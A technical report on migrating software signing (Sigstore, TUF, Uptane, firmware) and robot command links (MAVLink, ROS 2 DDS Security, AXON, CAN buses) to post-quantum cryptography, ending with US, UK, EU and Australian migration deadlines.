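Sigstore's signing process relies on elliptic curves. According to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), most steps use the 256-bit curve P-256 by default. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) requires P-256 or one of two larger curves for keys held in hardware, and Shor's algorithm would break all three.

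A developer's key is a poor target because it lasts only ten minutes, so the keys that matter most belong to Sigstore itself. Someone who recovered Fulcio's private key could issue certificates in any developer's name, but the false signatures would still have to appear in the log. Someone who also recovered Rekor's key could forge the proof that a signature is in the log, and a company watching the real log would not see the false signatures.

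### What a log can preserve

A user who downloads a 2026 model in 2040 may find a valid elliptic-curve signature on it. If a CRQC has existed since 2035, the signature alone can't show whether the developer made it in 2026 or a forger made it last week. A log entry or timestamp from 2026 would settle the question, but only if the forger can't fake that too, so a timestamp signed with RSA wouldn't help.

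Rekor's log is a tree of hashes, like the one in LMS, and Rekor regularly signs the hash at the top. In *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, Hayden-IO proposed that the Sigstore project add an ML-DSA-65 signature alongside the Ed25519 signature on this hash. Once quantum computers can forge elliptic-curve signatures, Sigstore could announce a cut-off date. Users would then accept an elliptic-curve signature only if its log entry came before the cut-off and a post-quantum signature on the log covered it. Files signed later would need their own post-quantum signatures.

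This protects old signatures efficiently, because the hash at the top depends on every earlier entry. A single ML-DSA signature made before the break can preserve the evidence for everything already in the log. Developers who still have their old files could instead sign them again with a post-quantum key, but a log would also protect models whose developers have closed or lost interest.

A log makes forgeries visible but does not block them. If an attacker recovered only Fulcio's key and logged a forged model, a robot checking the signature offline would still accept it. Someone would have to notice the entry and warn the robot's owner.

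*Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) compares ways to go further. A user now downloads about 6.5 kilobytes of signature and supporting evidence. Adding post-quantum signatures to the log raises this to about 16.9 kilobytes, and adding them to each certificate raises it to about 43.6. Letting one signature cover a batch of up to 295 certificates reduces the total to about 15.1 kilobytes, but every user would need new software. The extra size hardly matters for a model of several gigabytes, but it matters for Sigstore because it also signs huge numbers of small software packages and has to store the entries.

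All three of Conner's designs still use an elliptic-curve signature on the file itself. This weakness is limited as long as the certificates and log are post-quantum, because a forger who recovered a developer's temporary key months later would also need a log entry dated within the certificate's ten minutes. Google's fast quantum computer design, which would take about nine minutes to recover a key, is the only published one that might do so in time.

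Sigstore has no firm date for switching to post-quantum signatures. It planned to let users experiment with ML-DSA first and to change the public service once the Go programming language had a reliable, vetted implementation (Sigstore, 2025). By early 2026, the community had proposed a timeline but still had to work out the design (Sigstore, 2026). Conner also listed the timeline as an open question.

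Companies that run their own copy of Sigstore can move sooner. Trail of Bits helped add a list of permitted algorithms and wrote test versions of LMS and ML-DSA. The service's operator chooses from the list, so a signed file can't determine which algorithm is used. Some software for login tokens once accepted any token that named "none" as its signature algorithm, which let anyone forge one. A device that took the algorithm from each file would have a similar problem after migration, because a forger could specify the old elliptic curve.

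### Several keys with the same weakness

The Update Framework (TUF) is a widely used design for limiting the damage from a stolen signing key. It divides signing among four roles. Root keys name the keys for every role, targets keys approve the files, snapshot keys record which lists of files belong together, and a timestamp key regularly confirms that the information is current. The timestamp key has to be online, but a thief could do little more with it than delay news of updates. The root keys stay offline, and several of them must sign any change to the keys they name.

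Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. The Director repository specifies what each car should install, using online keys. The Image repository holds the software and relies mainly on offline keys. A computer that performs the full check installs a file only if both repositories list it. Uptane's suggested thresholds are five of the administrators' root keys for a repository with eight administrators, and three of four keys for the Image repository's targets role.

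These rules work well against theft because a thief would have to steal keys from several people or safes. They help much less against a CRQC because TUF publishes all the public keys in one file. If all eight root keys use the same elliptic curve, requiring five signatures only multiplies the attacker's work by five. Google's design would take 90 minutes to break five keys, and the neutral-atom design would take 50 days.

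Samuel and colleagues, who designed The Update Framework (TUF), wrote that an update system can't remain secure against an attacker who has all its keys and can answer requests from its users. They also listed weaknesses in cryptography as a danger and suggested using trusted algorithms and large keys, though large keys are little help against Shor's algorithm. According to TUF's specification, safe recovery is "nearly impossible" once attackers hold enough root keys.

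Mixing algorithms would restore the protection. Suppose two of the eight root keys use elliptic curves, two use ML-DSA and four use hash-based signatures. An attacker who broke both elliptic curves and structured lattices would have four keys, one short of the five needed. TUF allows any signature algorithm, but its standard software recommends only RSA and two elliptic-curve schemes, so a company would have to add ML-DSA and hash-based signatures to every device.

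TUF can also replace its own root keys. A company can publish a new root file with post-quantum keys, signed with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones, and devices will switch to it. The company has to publish this file, and its devices have to download it, before a CRQC exists. An expiry date on the old root file won't protect a device that missed the change, since TUF uses even an expired root file to check the next one.

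Under Uptane, a car looks for new Image repository root keys only when it has an update to install. To replace those keys, a manufacturer may therefore have to send a dummy update that just raises a version number. Some small computers in the car do only a partial check, verifying one signature from the Director. They can't securely replace keys through the normal process, and Uptane allows that signature to rely on a single key. In that case, an attacker with a CRQC would need to recover only that key to forge the signature, and the manufacturer would probably have to recall the cars to repair the damage.

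### LMS and XMSS in practice

LMS and XMSS suit firmware because checking a signature takes only hashing, which a boot chip already does. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) recommends hash-based signatures for firmware and secure boot and reports that LMS performs well on small processors. Signing is harder because the signer must never use the same one-time key for two different files.

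A ten-level LMS tree can produce 1,024 signatures. A robot maker that signs one update a week for ten years needs 520 of them. If it signs two images a week, one for the main computer and one for the motor controllers, it needs 1,040 and runs out eight weeks before the ten years are up. The table shows how long a key lasts at different signing rates.

| Levels in the tree | Signatures | One a week | One a day | One an hour |
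|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 19.7 years | 2.8 years | 43 days |
| 15 | 32,768 | 630 years | 90 years | 3.7 years |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 20,000 years | About 2,900 years | 120 years |

The maker can't add levels to the tree later without changing the public key, so it should count test builds and emergency fixes before choosing the tree's height. The maker can also stack trees, using keys in an upper tree to sign the public keys of lower ones. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) describes this method, called HSS. Two layers of ten-level trees allow about a million signatures, and the signer can create each lower tree when it needs it, but each signature is about twice as long.

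The HSM has to mark a one-time key as used before it releases the signature. If the power fails in between, the maker loses one signature, which is harmless when it has 504 to spare. NIST's rule that the keys never leave the hardware stops a restored backup from using one twice, but it also means a broken HSM could leave the maker unable to sign updates. One solution is to put two LMS public keys in each robot from the start, with their private keys in HSMs at different sites.

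LMS is a poor fit for keys that sign often, because each key can make only a limited number of signatures. *State Machine Model for The Update Framework (TUF)* (Romansky, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2025) describes a program that counts the signatures each TUF role makes and replaces keys as they run out. By default, the program issues one timestamp a day. At that rate, a key with a ten-level tree lasts less than three years, and ten years of timestamps would use four keys. The root keys would have to approve each replacement. LMS would suit the root and targets roles better, and ML-DSA would suit timestamps.

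Sigstore's 2025 plan describes the official advice to use LMS and XMSS as "superseded and no longer recommended", because software that must keep track of used keys is very difficult to write safely. That difficulty is real, but the advice has not been superseded for firmware. The NSA still accepts both schemes for that purpose, and in September 2026 Żarski and colleagues listed both as standardised. A manufacturer that signs once a week on one well-guarded machine can track used keys much more easily than a service with thousands of users.

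### SLH-DSA and ML-DSA

SLH-DSA is safer than LMS for a company without suitable hardware for LMS, because the signer doesn't have to keep count of its signatures. SLH-DSA signatures are larger, but the difference is negligible next to a firmware image of many megabytes. Cloudflare's comparison of signature schemes includes a variant meant for fewer than 2²⁴ signatures, about 16.8 million. A maker that signed once a week would take more than 300,000 years to reach that limit. The main drawback of SLH-DSA is that the NSA's rules exclude it.

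ML-DSA is the most convenient for general use, since it signs quickly and needs no counter. Stern (2026), who leads the NSA's work on quantum resistance, noted that the agency's rules exclude HashML-DSA-87, a version that signs a separately calculated hash of the file. A company can still avoid sending the whole file to its HSM, because ML-DSA begins by hashing the file together with a hash of the public key, and another computer can do that step and send the HSM the 64-byte result.

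The case against ML-DSA, whose security depends on structured lattices, is strongest for a key that has to last for decades. *Beyond LWE* (2026) found that a quantum break of a problem closely related to lattices would add no new attack on hash functions. If lattice attacks improve, a company can replace an ML-DSA key on its servers but not one in a robot's read-only memory, so a hash-based scheme such as LMS or SLH-DSA is the better choice for the robot's key.

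### Why firmware signatures should move first

The NSA now advises organisations to give priority to quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which it says may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", gHale reports. Even Keenan Skelly, a security executive who called the reaction to Anthropic's lattice paper a "planet-sized overreaction", singled out this part of the advice, telling gHale that organisations "can't patch [their] way to post-quantum" on equipment with factory-set cryptography.

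One objection to worrying about forgery now is that the quantum computer it would require doesn't exist yet. Sigstore made a version of this argument in 2025. It pointed out that adversaries can collect encrypted data to decrypt later but can't do the same with signatures, and concluded that ordinary internet users needn't worry much. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) calls the threat "Trust Now, Forge Later", which makes it sound more like harvesting encrypted data than it is.

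The objection is sound for software whose keys are easy to change. A company that can replace the trusted keys on all its servers in a week could safely wait until a CRQC looked close, provided it got some warning. If elliptic curves have undisclosed weaknesses, as Valsorda suspects, the company would get no warning.

A robot with a fixed key is different because its maker must choose the key years before any forgery. A robot sold in 2027 with a working life of fifteen years would still accept its factory key in 2042, and even Gershteyn and Alber, whose forecast is later than most, put the chance of a CRQC by 2040 at nearly 30%. Autocrypt's *Post Quantum PKI for Next-Gen Vehicle Security*, from a company that sells such products, puts a vehicle's working life at 10 to 15 years. Trail of Bits notes that firmware signed today might stay in use for 20 years.

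Promising to upgrade the robot later doesn't solve the problem if its first key is an elliptic-curve key. The robot would use that key to check the upgrade, so an attacker who broke the key could forge one. Stern advises buyers to make sure all new hardware can at least be upgraded to full quantum resistance, and adds that this probably requires a quantum-resistant signature for the root of trust.

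## Command links between operators, robots and actuators

A robot that checks its software correctly will still obey a forged command if its command link accepts one. For example, when a technician steers an inspection robot at a power station 200 kilometres away, each instruction might travel from the technician's browser to the manufacturer's cloud service, over a mobile network to the robot, between several programs on the robot's computer, and along a cable to the motors. Some of these links use public-key cryptography, some rely only on a key that both ends already share, and some have no protection.

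A CRQC would break only the public-key steps, so links with a strong shared key would remain secure. A link with no authentication gains nothing from post-quantum algorithms, because anyone who can reach it can already send commands over it.

### Cloud services and mobile networks

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) describes robots that take commands through the manufacturer's servers. The operator and the robot each connect to the servers, usually over TLS, and the servers decrypt each command before passing it on. Both connections therefore need post-quantum protection. If the manufacturer upgrades only the operators' connections and leaves the robots' on elliptic curves, an eavesdropper near a robot can still record its video for later decryption. The robots also rely on certificates to identify the servers, so once a CRQC exists, its owner could recover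 the private key of a certificate authority the robots trust, pose as the servers and command all the robots.

Post-quantum TLS is fast enough for these connections. *Analysis of Post-Quantum Cryptography in User Equipment in 5G and Beyond* (2025) reports an average handshake time of 23 milliseconds with ML-DSA-44 signatures. Sabouri considers delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds acceptable for steering a quadruped with a handheld controller. The handshake happens only once per connection.

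*Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that neither post-quantum methods nor quantum key distribution (QKD) is a near-term solution for ordinary feedback control. This is fair for QKD, which sends keys as quantum signals that reveal eavesdropping and needs special transmitters and receivers at both ends. But the claim about post-quantum methods is too broad, because one of them, ML-KEM, runs in software when the connection opens and adds nothing to the messages that follow.

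The mobile network also protects the radio link. A phone or robot shares a secret key, stored in its SIM card, with its home network. They use this key to prove the device's identity and derive symmetric encryption keys. A CRQC would not break this. However, 5G encrypts the SIM's identity number with elliptic-curve cryptography, so someone who had recorded the traffic could later use a CRQC to learn which SIM had been where. The mobile network's encryption covers only the network's part of the route, so the robot still needs TLS or something similar.

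### Radio links near the robot

Drones and ground robots often use other radios when they are close to the operator or out of mobile coverage. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (Shelby, 2026) compares eight families of link that drones use, and the table draws mainly on that comparison.

| Link | How a device proves its identity | Encryption | Public-key step that a CRQC would break |
|---|---|---|---|
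| 4G and 5G | Secret key in the SIM | Symmetric | Only the hiding of the SIM's identity in 5G |
| Wi-Fi, WPA2 with a password | Shared password | AES | None |
| Wi-Fi, WPA3 with a password | Shared password | AES | The key exchange, which also protects weak passwords from guessing |
| Wi-Fi with company logins | Often certificates | AES | Certificates and key exchange |
| Bluetooth Low Energy, newer pairing | Pairing between two devices | AES | Key exchange |
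| DJI OcuSync, for drones | Certificates on recent enterprise models | AES-256 | Probably the certificates; DJI does not publish the design |
| LoRaWAN, for long range | AES-128 key in the device | AES-128 | None |
| Meshtastic, a mesh of LoRa radios | One key for the whole channel | AES-256 | None for channel messages |
| MAVLink 1 | Nothing | None | None |
| MAVLink 2 | Optional shared key | None | None |

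A link marked "None" in the last column can still be insecure. Anyone with the Meshtastic channel key can pose as any other member, and MAVLink 1 accepts commands from any transmitter on the right frequency.

### MAVLink 2 and its shared key

MAVLink (Micro Air Vehicle Link) carries commands and sensor readings between a ground station and a vehicle running ArduPilot or PX4, the two main open-source autopilots. Version 2 can add a 13-byte "signature" to each message. According to *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (2019), the sender hashes a secret key together with the message, a link number and a timestamp, then keeps the first 48 bits of the SHA-256 result. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the bits differ. The timestamp stops someone from replaying an old command.

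Despite its name, this is a symmetric tag, so anyone who can check it can also create it. If thirty drones share one key, a person who extracts it from a captured drone can command the other twenty-nine. Shor's algorithm does not help an attacker forge the tag, though, and guessing it is impractical. On a 250-kilobit-per-second radio, the fastest Shelby lists for MAVLink, an attacker could send about 1,200 of the shortest signed messages a second and would wait more than 7,000 years on average for one correct guess.

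MAVLink 2 signing does not encrypt messages, so anyone within range can read the drone's position and commands without a quantum computer. The common SiK telemetry radios can encrypt the link with AES-128, but Shelby notes that all radios in a network use the same fixed key. Someone who recorded a year of flights and later took the key from one lost radio could read them all. Hybrid key exchange provides forward secrecy, which would prevent this even if no cryptographically relevant quantum computer were ever built.

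### DDS Security in ROS 2

ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is the most widely used software framework for new robots. A robot's software runs as separate programs, such as one that reads the camera, one that plans a route and one that sets wheel speeds, which exchange messages on named channels called topics. By default, these messages travel over the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG). *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that since 2025 ROS 2 has given a newer system, Zenoh, the same top level of support as DDS. Zenoh can use TLS, which raises the same questions about key exchange and certificates.

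With DDS Security, an optional extension of DDS, each protected process needs six files (Fazzari, 2019, *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*). Three establish its identity: a private key, a certificate, and the certificate of the authority that vouches for identities. The others are the certificate of the authority that grants permissions, a signed governance file with rules for the whole network, and a signed permissions file that lists the topics the process may use. A camera program's permissions might let it publish images but not wheel speeds.

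Suppose a planning program on an operator's laptop wants to send wheel speeds to a controller on a robot. Blanco-Romero, Lorenzo and colleagues (2024), in *PQSec-DDS*, set out the handshake, which has three messages:

1. The planner sends its certificate, its permissions file, a random number and a Diffie-Hellman share, which plays the same part as a key share in TLS.
2. The controller checks the certificate. It replies with its own certificate, permissions file, share and random number, and signs both random numbers.
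3. The planner checks the reply and sends back its own signature over the random numbers.

Both programs then calculate the same shared secret from the two shares. They use it to protect the keys they send each other, and use those keys with AES to protect the messages. The controller accepts wheel speeds only if the planner's permissions file allows them.

| Step | Algorithm in DDS Security | What a CRQC would allow |
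|---|---|---|
| Checking certificates | RSA-2048 or a 256-bit elliptic curve | Forging a new member of the network |
| Checking governance and permissions files | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | Granting a process permissions it should not have |
| Signing the random numbers | The process's own RSA or elliptic-curve key | Posing as that process |
| Agreeing on the shared secret | Diffie-Hellman, 2048-bit or on a 256-bit curve | Reading recorded sessions, or forging messages in a live one |
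| Deriving keys | SHA-256 | Nothing practical |
| Protecting messages | AES | Nothing practical |

DDS Security uses temporary Diffie-Hellman keys, according to the specification text in OMG's list of revisions, *DDS-SECURITY 1.1 RTF Avatar*. This gives it forward secrecy, but as in TLS, forward secrecy does not protect against a CRQC. A publisher normally uses one key for all the subscribers to a topic, so breaking its handshake with any one of them would be enough to read that topic.

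The authority's key is the most valuable target for forgery. ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore* shows that the standard tools create a single authority for both identities and permissions, with a 256-bit elliptic-curve key and a certificate valid for ten years. The tutorial suggests keeping the private key offline, which protects it well from thieves but not from a CRQC. It also says a whole fleet may share one authority. In that case, computing one private key would let an attacker create a controller that every robot in the fleet accepts. Giving each robot its own authority would force the attacker to compute a separate key for each one.

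Blanco-Romero and colleagues designed a plugin that replaces the Diffie-Hellman shares with a post-quantum public key and ciphertext, and the handshake signatures with post-quantum ones. The three handshake messages keep their order. The plugin changes only the authentication part of DDS Security, so a full migration would also need post-quantum signatures on the governance and permissions files. It can work with the open-source DDS implementations Cyclone DDS and OpenDDS. In 2024 it could not work with Fast DDS, the default in most ROS 2 releases, because Fast DDS did not accept external security plugins.

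Blanco-Romero and colleagues left speed tests for later, but the published sizes allow an estimate of the handshake traffic. With ML-KEM-768 and ML-DSA-44, the keys, certificates and signatures in the three handshake messages total at least 19.4 kilobytes, compared with about 0.6 on a 256-bit curve. Each pair of processes normally runs its own handshake, so a robot with 50 protected processes would run 1,225 handshakes and send about 24 megabytes, which takes about two seconds on a 100-megabit network. That is tolerable at startup, but the delay could be significant over a weak radio link. Grouping programs into fewer processes would reduce it.

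The DDS Security standard doesn't yet specify post-quantum algorithms. In June 2025, *Add support for using post-quantum cryptographic algorithms* (Pardo-Castellote, 2025) asked OMG to add them, and OMG still listed the request as open that December. Its one specific suggestion concerns the hash function that identifies data types, which is much less urgent than the key exchange. According to OMG's *DDS Security — Open Issues*, the standard also has no common way to replace an expiring certificate without restarting the connection. A robot that runs for months must therefore either stop or depend on one supplier's own solution.

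### AXON

*AXON* (Sánchez de la Fuente, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement for DDS in ROS 2 that, unlike the standard, requires post-quantum key exchange from the start. AXON uses shared memory between programs on one computer and QUIC between computers. In its default "classic" mode, it offers only the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768. A computer that can't use the hybrid can't connect, so an attacker can't force two machines back to elliptic curves alone.

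But AXON's classic mode does not check who is at the other end. Each computer creates its own certificate, and the other accepts it without checking it against a certificate authority or a stored fingerprint. An attacker with an ordinary computer could therefore sit between the two and change the commands. Sánchez de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to add certificate checks. Classic mode better protects a camera feed recorded today from later decryption than DDS Security does. For commands, DDS Security with elliptic-curve certificates is safer until a CRQC exists, because it identifies the sender.

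AXON also has a QKD mode, in which a key service gives both computers a 256-bit secret. A computer needs the secret to connect, so this mode does authenticate its peers if the service delivers each key only to the right machines. By default, the key that encrypts messages changes after every ten messages sent. But this mode gives up forward secrecy, so someone who obtained the starting secret could read the QUIC layer of a recorded session. In both modes, the announcements that computers use to find each other are unauthenticated, which makes false announcements and failed connections possible.

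Nobody has measured how much delay either mode adds, and Sánchez de la Fuente and colleagues have not yet run a controlled trial of the redesigned security between two computers. AXON also can't exchange messages with ordinary DDS programs, and both ends must use the same mode, so an owner would have to simultaneously switch every computer that shares messages.

### Cables to the motors

Inside the robot, the main computer usually sends position or torque commands to motor controllers over a wired network such as CAN (Controller Area Network) or EtherCAT. Neither normally authenticates or encrypts messages, so a motor controller acts on any correctly formed message, whoever sent it. Anyone who attaches a device to the network, or takes over a computer connected to it, can therefore move the motors.

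Post-quantum signatures would be too large for a robot's CAN bus. A classic CAN message carries at most 8 bytes of data, so one ML-DSA-44 signature would fill 303 messages. Sending them on a 1-megabit-per-second bus would take at least 34 milliseconds, but legged robots correct their balance every 1 to 10 milliseconds. Carmakers have the same problem and use short symmetric tags instead. One profile of their Secure Onboard Communication standard adds a 24-bit tag and an 8-bit counter, which together take up half the data in a classic CAN message.

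A robot maker could copy this method, with a separate key for each robot, and a CRQC would not weaken it much. The motor controllers also need the keys, and if the maker installs them at the factory, the bus needs no public-key cryptography. Otherwise the main computer is the only barrier between the outside links and the motors, and the motors' protection depends mostly on its secure boot and command checks.

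### Recorded data and live forgeries

A command to turn left is worthless to an eavesdropper a minute later, but the same connection may carry maps and video that stay useful for much longer. An inspection robot's recordings could show the locations of a power station's pumps, doors and cameras, and most of that layout will be the same in fifteen years. Hybrid key exchange is therefore urgent for maps and video. Logs of patrol times reveal when a guard robot is elsewhere, but changing the schedule is enough to make them useless.

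One way to forge a live command is to obtain the operator's long-term identity key, either by stealing it or by using a CRQC to recover it from the public key, and then open a new connection as the operator. Even a slow CRQC would be fast enough, because a ten-year certificate leaves plenty of time to recover the key.

An attacker could instead recover the session key while the connection is still open. A ten-minute drone flight leaves almost no time for this, even with the fastest published quantum computer design. A warehouse robot is more exposed if its programs run for a month between restarts. An attacker whose quantum computer needs ten days to break one key exchange would then have up to twenty days to send commands. Starting a new key exchange every day would prevent this, but it wouldn't help against a recovered identity key.

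The usual advice to replace key exchange first therefore protects a robot's data sooner than its commands. Protecting the commands depends more on replacing the certificates. That replacement can wait until shortly before a CRQC exists, provided the owner can change the certificates on every robot in time.

### The cost of signing every command

Most command links lack the bandwidth to carry a post-quantum signature with every command. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes, or 19,360 bits. Sending one over a 19.2-kilobit-per-second telemetry radio takes just over a second. A controller that sends 1,000 commands a second would need 19.4 megabits per second for the signatures alone.

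| Added to each message | Bytes | Time at 19.2 kbit/s | Time at 250 kbit/s | Bandwidth at 1,000 messages a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44 signature | 2,420 | 1.01 s | 77 ms | 19.4 Mbit/s |
| FN-DSA-512 signature (unfinished standard) | 666 | 278 ms | 21 ms | 5.3 Mbit/s |
| Ed25519 signature | 64 | 27 ms | 2 ms | 0.51 Mbit/s |
| AES-GCM tag | 16 | 7 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.13 Mbit/s |
| MAVLink 2 tag, link number and timestamp | 13 | 5 ms | 0.4 ms | 0.10 Mbit/s |

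*WEPWAWET-CORE* (El-Hadedy and Hwu, 2026) found that a typical flight computer takes a median of 0.89 milliseconds to create an ML-DSA-44 signature in software. That would just fit a 1-millisecond cycle, but signing takes a random number of attempts. About 45% of signatures need more attempts than the median one and would probably miss the deadline.

Post-quantum signatures therefore belong in the handshake, where the two ends use them once to prove their identities, and symmetric tags should protect the commands that follow. But because both ends hold the symmetric key, a recorded tag can't prove to an accident investigator whether the operator or the robot created a command. If several robots share the key, any of them could have created it. Where that matters, the operator can sign rare and important instructions, such as a new flight plan, and leave the continuous stream to symmetric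 tags. The signature adds about 2.4% to the size of a 100-kilobyte plan.

### Tests on drones and spacecraft

Researchers have designed several post-quantum handshakes for drones and have mostly measured their computing time. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication...* (Yadav, Dixit and Kasbekar, 2026) combines Kyber-512, the scheme that became ML-KEM-512, with a circuit whose tiny manufacturing differences act as a fingerprint. The drone uses the fingerprint to recreate its secret at each connection instead of storing it, which makes the drone hard to clone.

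The handshake takes a calculated 9.2 milliseconds of computing, including 3.85 milliseconds to recreate the secret. It was not run on a drone. The Kyber times come from published measurements on a small processor, and some of the other times are estimates. The total excludes generating the drone's temporary Kyber key, which the drone does in advance.

On a slow radio running at 19.2 kilobits per second, the four messages (13,696 bits in total) take 0.71 seconds to send, nearly 80 times as long as the calculations. An earlier design that Yadav and colleagues use for comparison would take 2.3 seconds because its Dilithium signatures bring the total to about 44,800 bits. A drone can tolerate either delay before take-off, but not while it switches between radios in flight.

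Yadav and colleagues also checked their protocol with ProVerif, a program that searches for logical flaws in protocols. It confirmed that the session key and the drone's fingerprint secret stay secret, and that the drone authenticates itself to the ground station. This authentication protects the ground station from a false drone. A drone that takes orders also needs proof that the ground station is genuine, but they did not check for this.

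One system in the review, pqRID, ran on a drone. It took 9 milliseconds to authenticate on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. It protects Remote ID, the identity and position that drones must broadcast in the US and Europe, but it doesn't protect commands.

El-Hadedy and Hwu came closest to a working command link. They connected two spacecraft computers, each running flight software, an imaging task and attitude control, which keeps the craft pointing the right way. The computers exchanged 3,575 signed frames, each with a sequence number to prevent replays. The receivers accepted every frame, and attitude control ran 100 times a second without missing a deadline.

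A special circuit did the signing and kept the private key where the main processor could not access it. The processor spent a fixed 0.53 milliseconds on each signature. Signing in software took a median of 0.89 milliseconds but can take several times that, so the fixed time makes the rest of the schedule predictable. The test shows that signing each command is feasible when a link is fast and commands are few. It used ML-DSA-44, but the NSA requires ML-DSA-87 for national security systems, and its signatures are nearly twice as large.

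*Post Quantum Secure Command and Control of Mobile Agents* (2020) added post-quantum algorithms to a secured version of the original ROS and found that connections opened "orders of magnitude faster" than with standard IPsec, a protocol for encrypting network traffic. The test ran on virtual machines and used BLISS signatures and NTRU key exchange, neither of which is among today's standards. It also compared modern AES with the much slower 3DES cipher, so its message-rate figures are of little use for estimating how much post-quantum algorithms slow communication.

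### Security switched off and shared keys

Many robots have weaker links than any of these designs. According to the ROS 2 documentation, security is off by default, even if the necessary files are present. Once an owner turns it on, a process with missing or faulty files still starts without protection unless the owner also selects strict enforcement. Protected processes will not communicate with it, but two unprotected processes can exchange messages while the owner believes the system is secure.

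Security slows messages, which gives owners a reason to leave it off. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that DDS Security raised delays in ROS 2 to about 1.55 times the unprotected level, a virtual private network (VPN) to about 3.06 times, and the two together to about 4.19 times. Most of the added delay recurs with every message, so post-quantum handshakes would hardly change it. The figures also suggest that DDS Security is a better choice than a VPN for owners who need fast responses.

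When robots in a fleet share keys, compromising one puts the others at risk. Sabouri found that each Boston Dynamics Spot has its own cryptographic keys, while Unitree's robots have had flaws in credentials shared across the whole fleet. In one case, researchers showed that an attack could spread from robot to robot over Bluetooth. Unitree's robots also stayed constantly connected to the manufacturer's servers through a service called CloudSail, which could have given outsiders access without the operator's knowledge. A 50-kilogram quadruped running at 3 metres a second has about 225 joules of kinetic energy, enough to injure someone badly.

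Shelby reports that some DJI drones used WEP, a Wi-Fi encryption method that has been obsolete for two decades. Shelby also reports that DJI's DroneID broadcasts, which the company had said were encrypted, revealed the positions of the drone and its operator. Most implementations of Remote ID don't authenticate messages, so anyone can broadcast a false one.

The evidence shows that these defaults and known flaws are common in products on sale, but not what share of working robots has them. Sabouri surveyed about 130 sources, only 15 of which involved direct tests of quadrupeds, and the comparison of commercial robots relies on public documents.

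An owner of such a robot should turn on authentication before worrying about quantum computers, but the settings affect security against both current and quantum attacks. If the owner uses the standard ROS 2 tools in 2027, the new certificate authority's elliptic-curve certificate will be valid until 2037. When first turning on security, the owner can choose a shorter validity period and a separate authority for each robot, which would reduce what a CRQC could do with one recovered key.

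## How far the migration has come

Browsers and the largest websites now mostly use hybrid key exchange, but almost no public website has a certificate with a post-quantum signature. Governments want both changes finished on their most important systems by about 2030 or 2031, and most want the rest finished by 2035. The United States shortened its deadlines in 2026 and will probably shorten them again.

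### The official timetable

NIST decides which algorithms US federal agencies may use, and many companies and other governments follow its choices. It published the final version of its transition report on 27 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Agencies may still use a deprecated algorithm if the data's owner accepts the risk, but they may not protect anything new with a disallowed one.

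The 2024 draft deprecated only the weakest keys after 2030, including RSA-2048, and left 256-bit elliptic curves fully approved until 2035. Ivezic (2026) notes in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the 2030 date now covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size. The change makes sense because longer keys add little protection against Shor's algorithm. In the estimates that Żarski and colleagues collected, breaking RSA-2048 takes 1,399 logical qubits and breaking RSA-3072 takes 2,043.

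The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Agencies must move their "high value assets" and "high impact systems" to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. News reports disagree about the deadline for the rest. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, wrote that the order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin wrote that it gave agencies until 2035 to finish. The order sets no deadline for other federal systems, so NIST's 2035 limit applies to them.

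National Security Systems, which hold classified information or serve the military, follow the NSA's rules instead. The NSA's list of approved algorithms, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), dates from 2022. In an October press release, NSA (2026) confirmed that new commercial equipment for these systems must be able to run quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and that agencies have until 2030 to phase out older equipment that can't. Otto describes the first rule more strictly, as a requirement to use the algorithms from 1 January. Under the NSA's wording, a supplier could sell a router that can run ML-KEM after a change of settings, even if the buyer never makes that change.

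| Authority | Applies to | Dates | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | US federal use of RSA and elliptic curves | Deprecated after 2030; disallowed after 2035 | October: the 2030 date now covers all key sizes. December: NIST promised an earlier schedule |
| US executive order | Most important federal systems, except National Security Systems | Key exchange by end of 2030; signatures by end of 2031 | New in June |
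| US executive order | Federal contractors that a coming rule will define | NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by end of 2030 | Proposed rule due by 19 December |
| NSA, CNSA 2.0 | New purchases for National Security Systems | From 1 January 2027 | Confirmed in October |
| NSA, CNSA 2.0 | Existing equipment that can't run the new algorithms | Phased out by 2030 | Confirmed in October |
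| NSA, CNSA 2.0 | Software and firmware signing | Preferred from 2025; nothing else by 2030 | The December advisory asked for faster work |
| UK, NCSC | All organisations, especially large ones and critical infrastructure | Plan by 2028; highest priorities by 2031; everything by 2035 | Same dates, with a call for urgent action in December |
| EU roadmap | Member states | Start by end of 2026; high-risk uses by end of 2030; medium-risk uses by end of 2035 | Żarski and colleagues still cite the 2025 roadmap |
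| Australia, Australian Signals Directorate | Government agencies and others that follow its security manual | Plan by end of 2026; start on critical systems by end of 2028; finish by end of 2030 | Joined the December call for speed |

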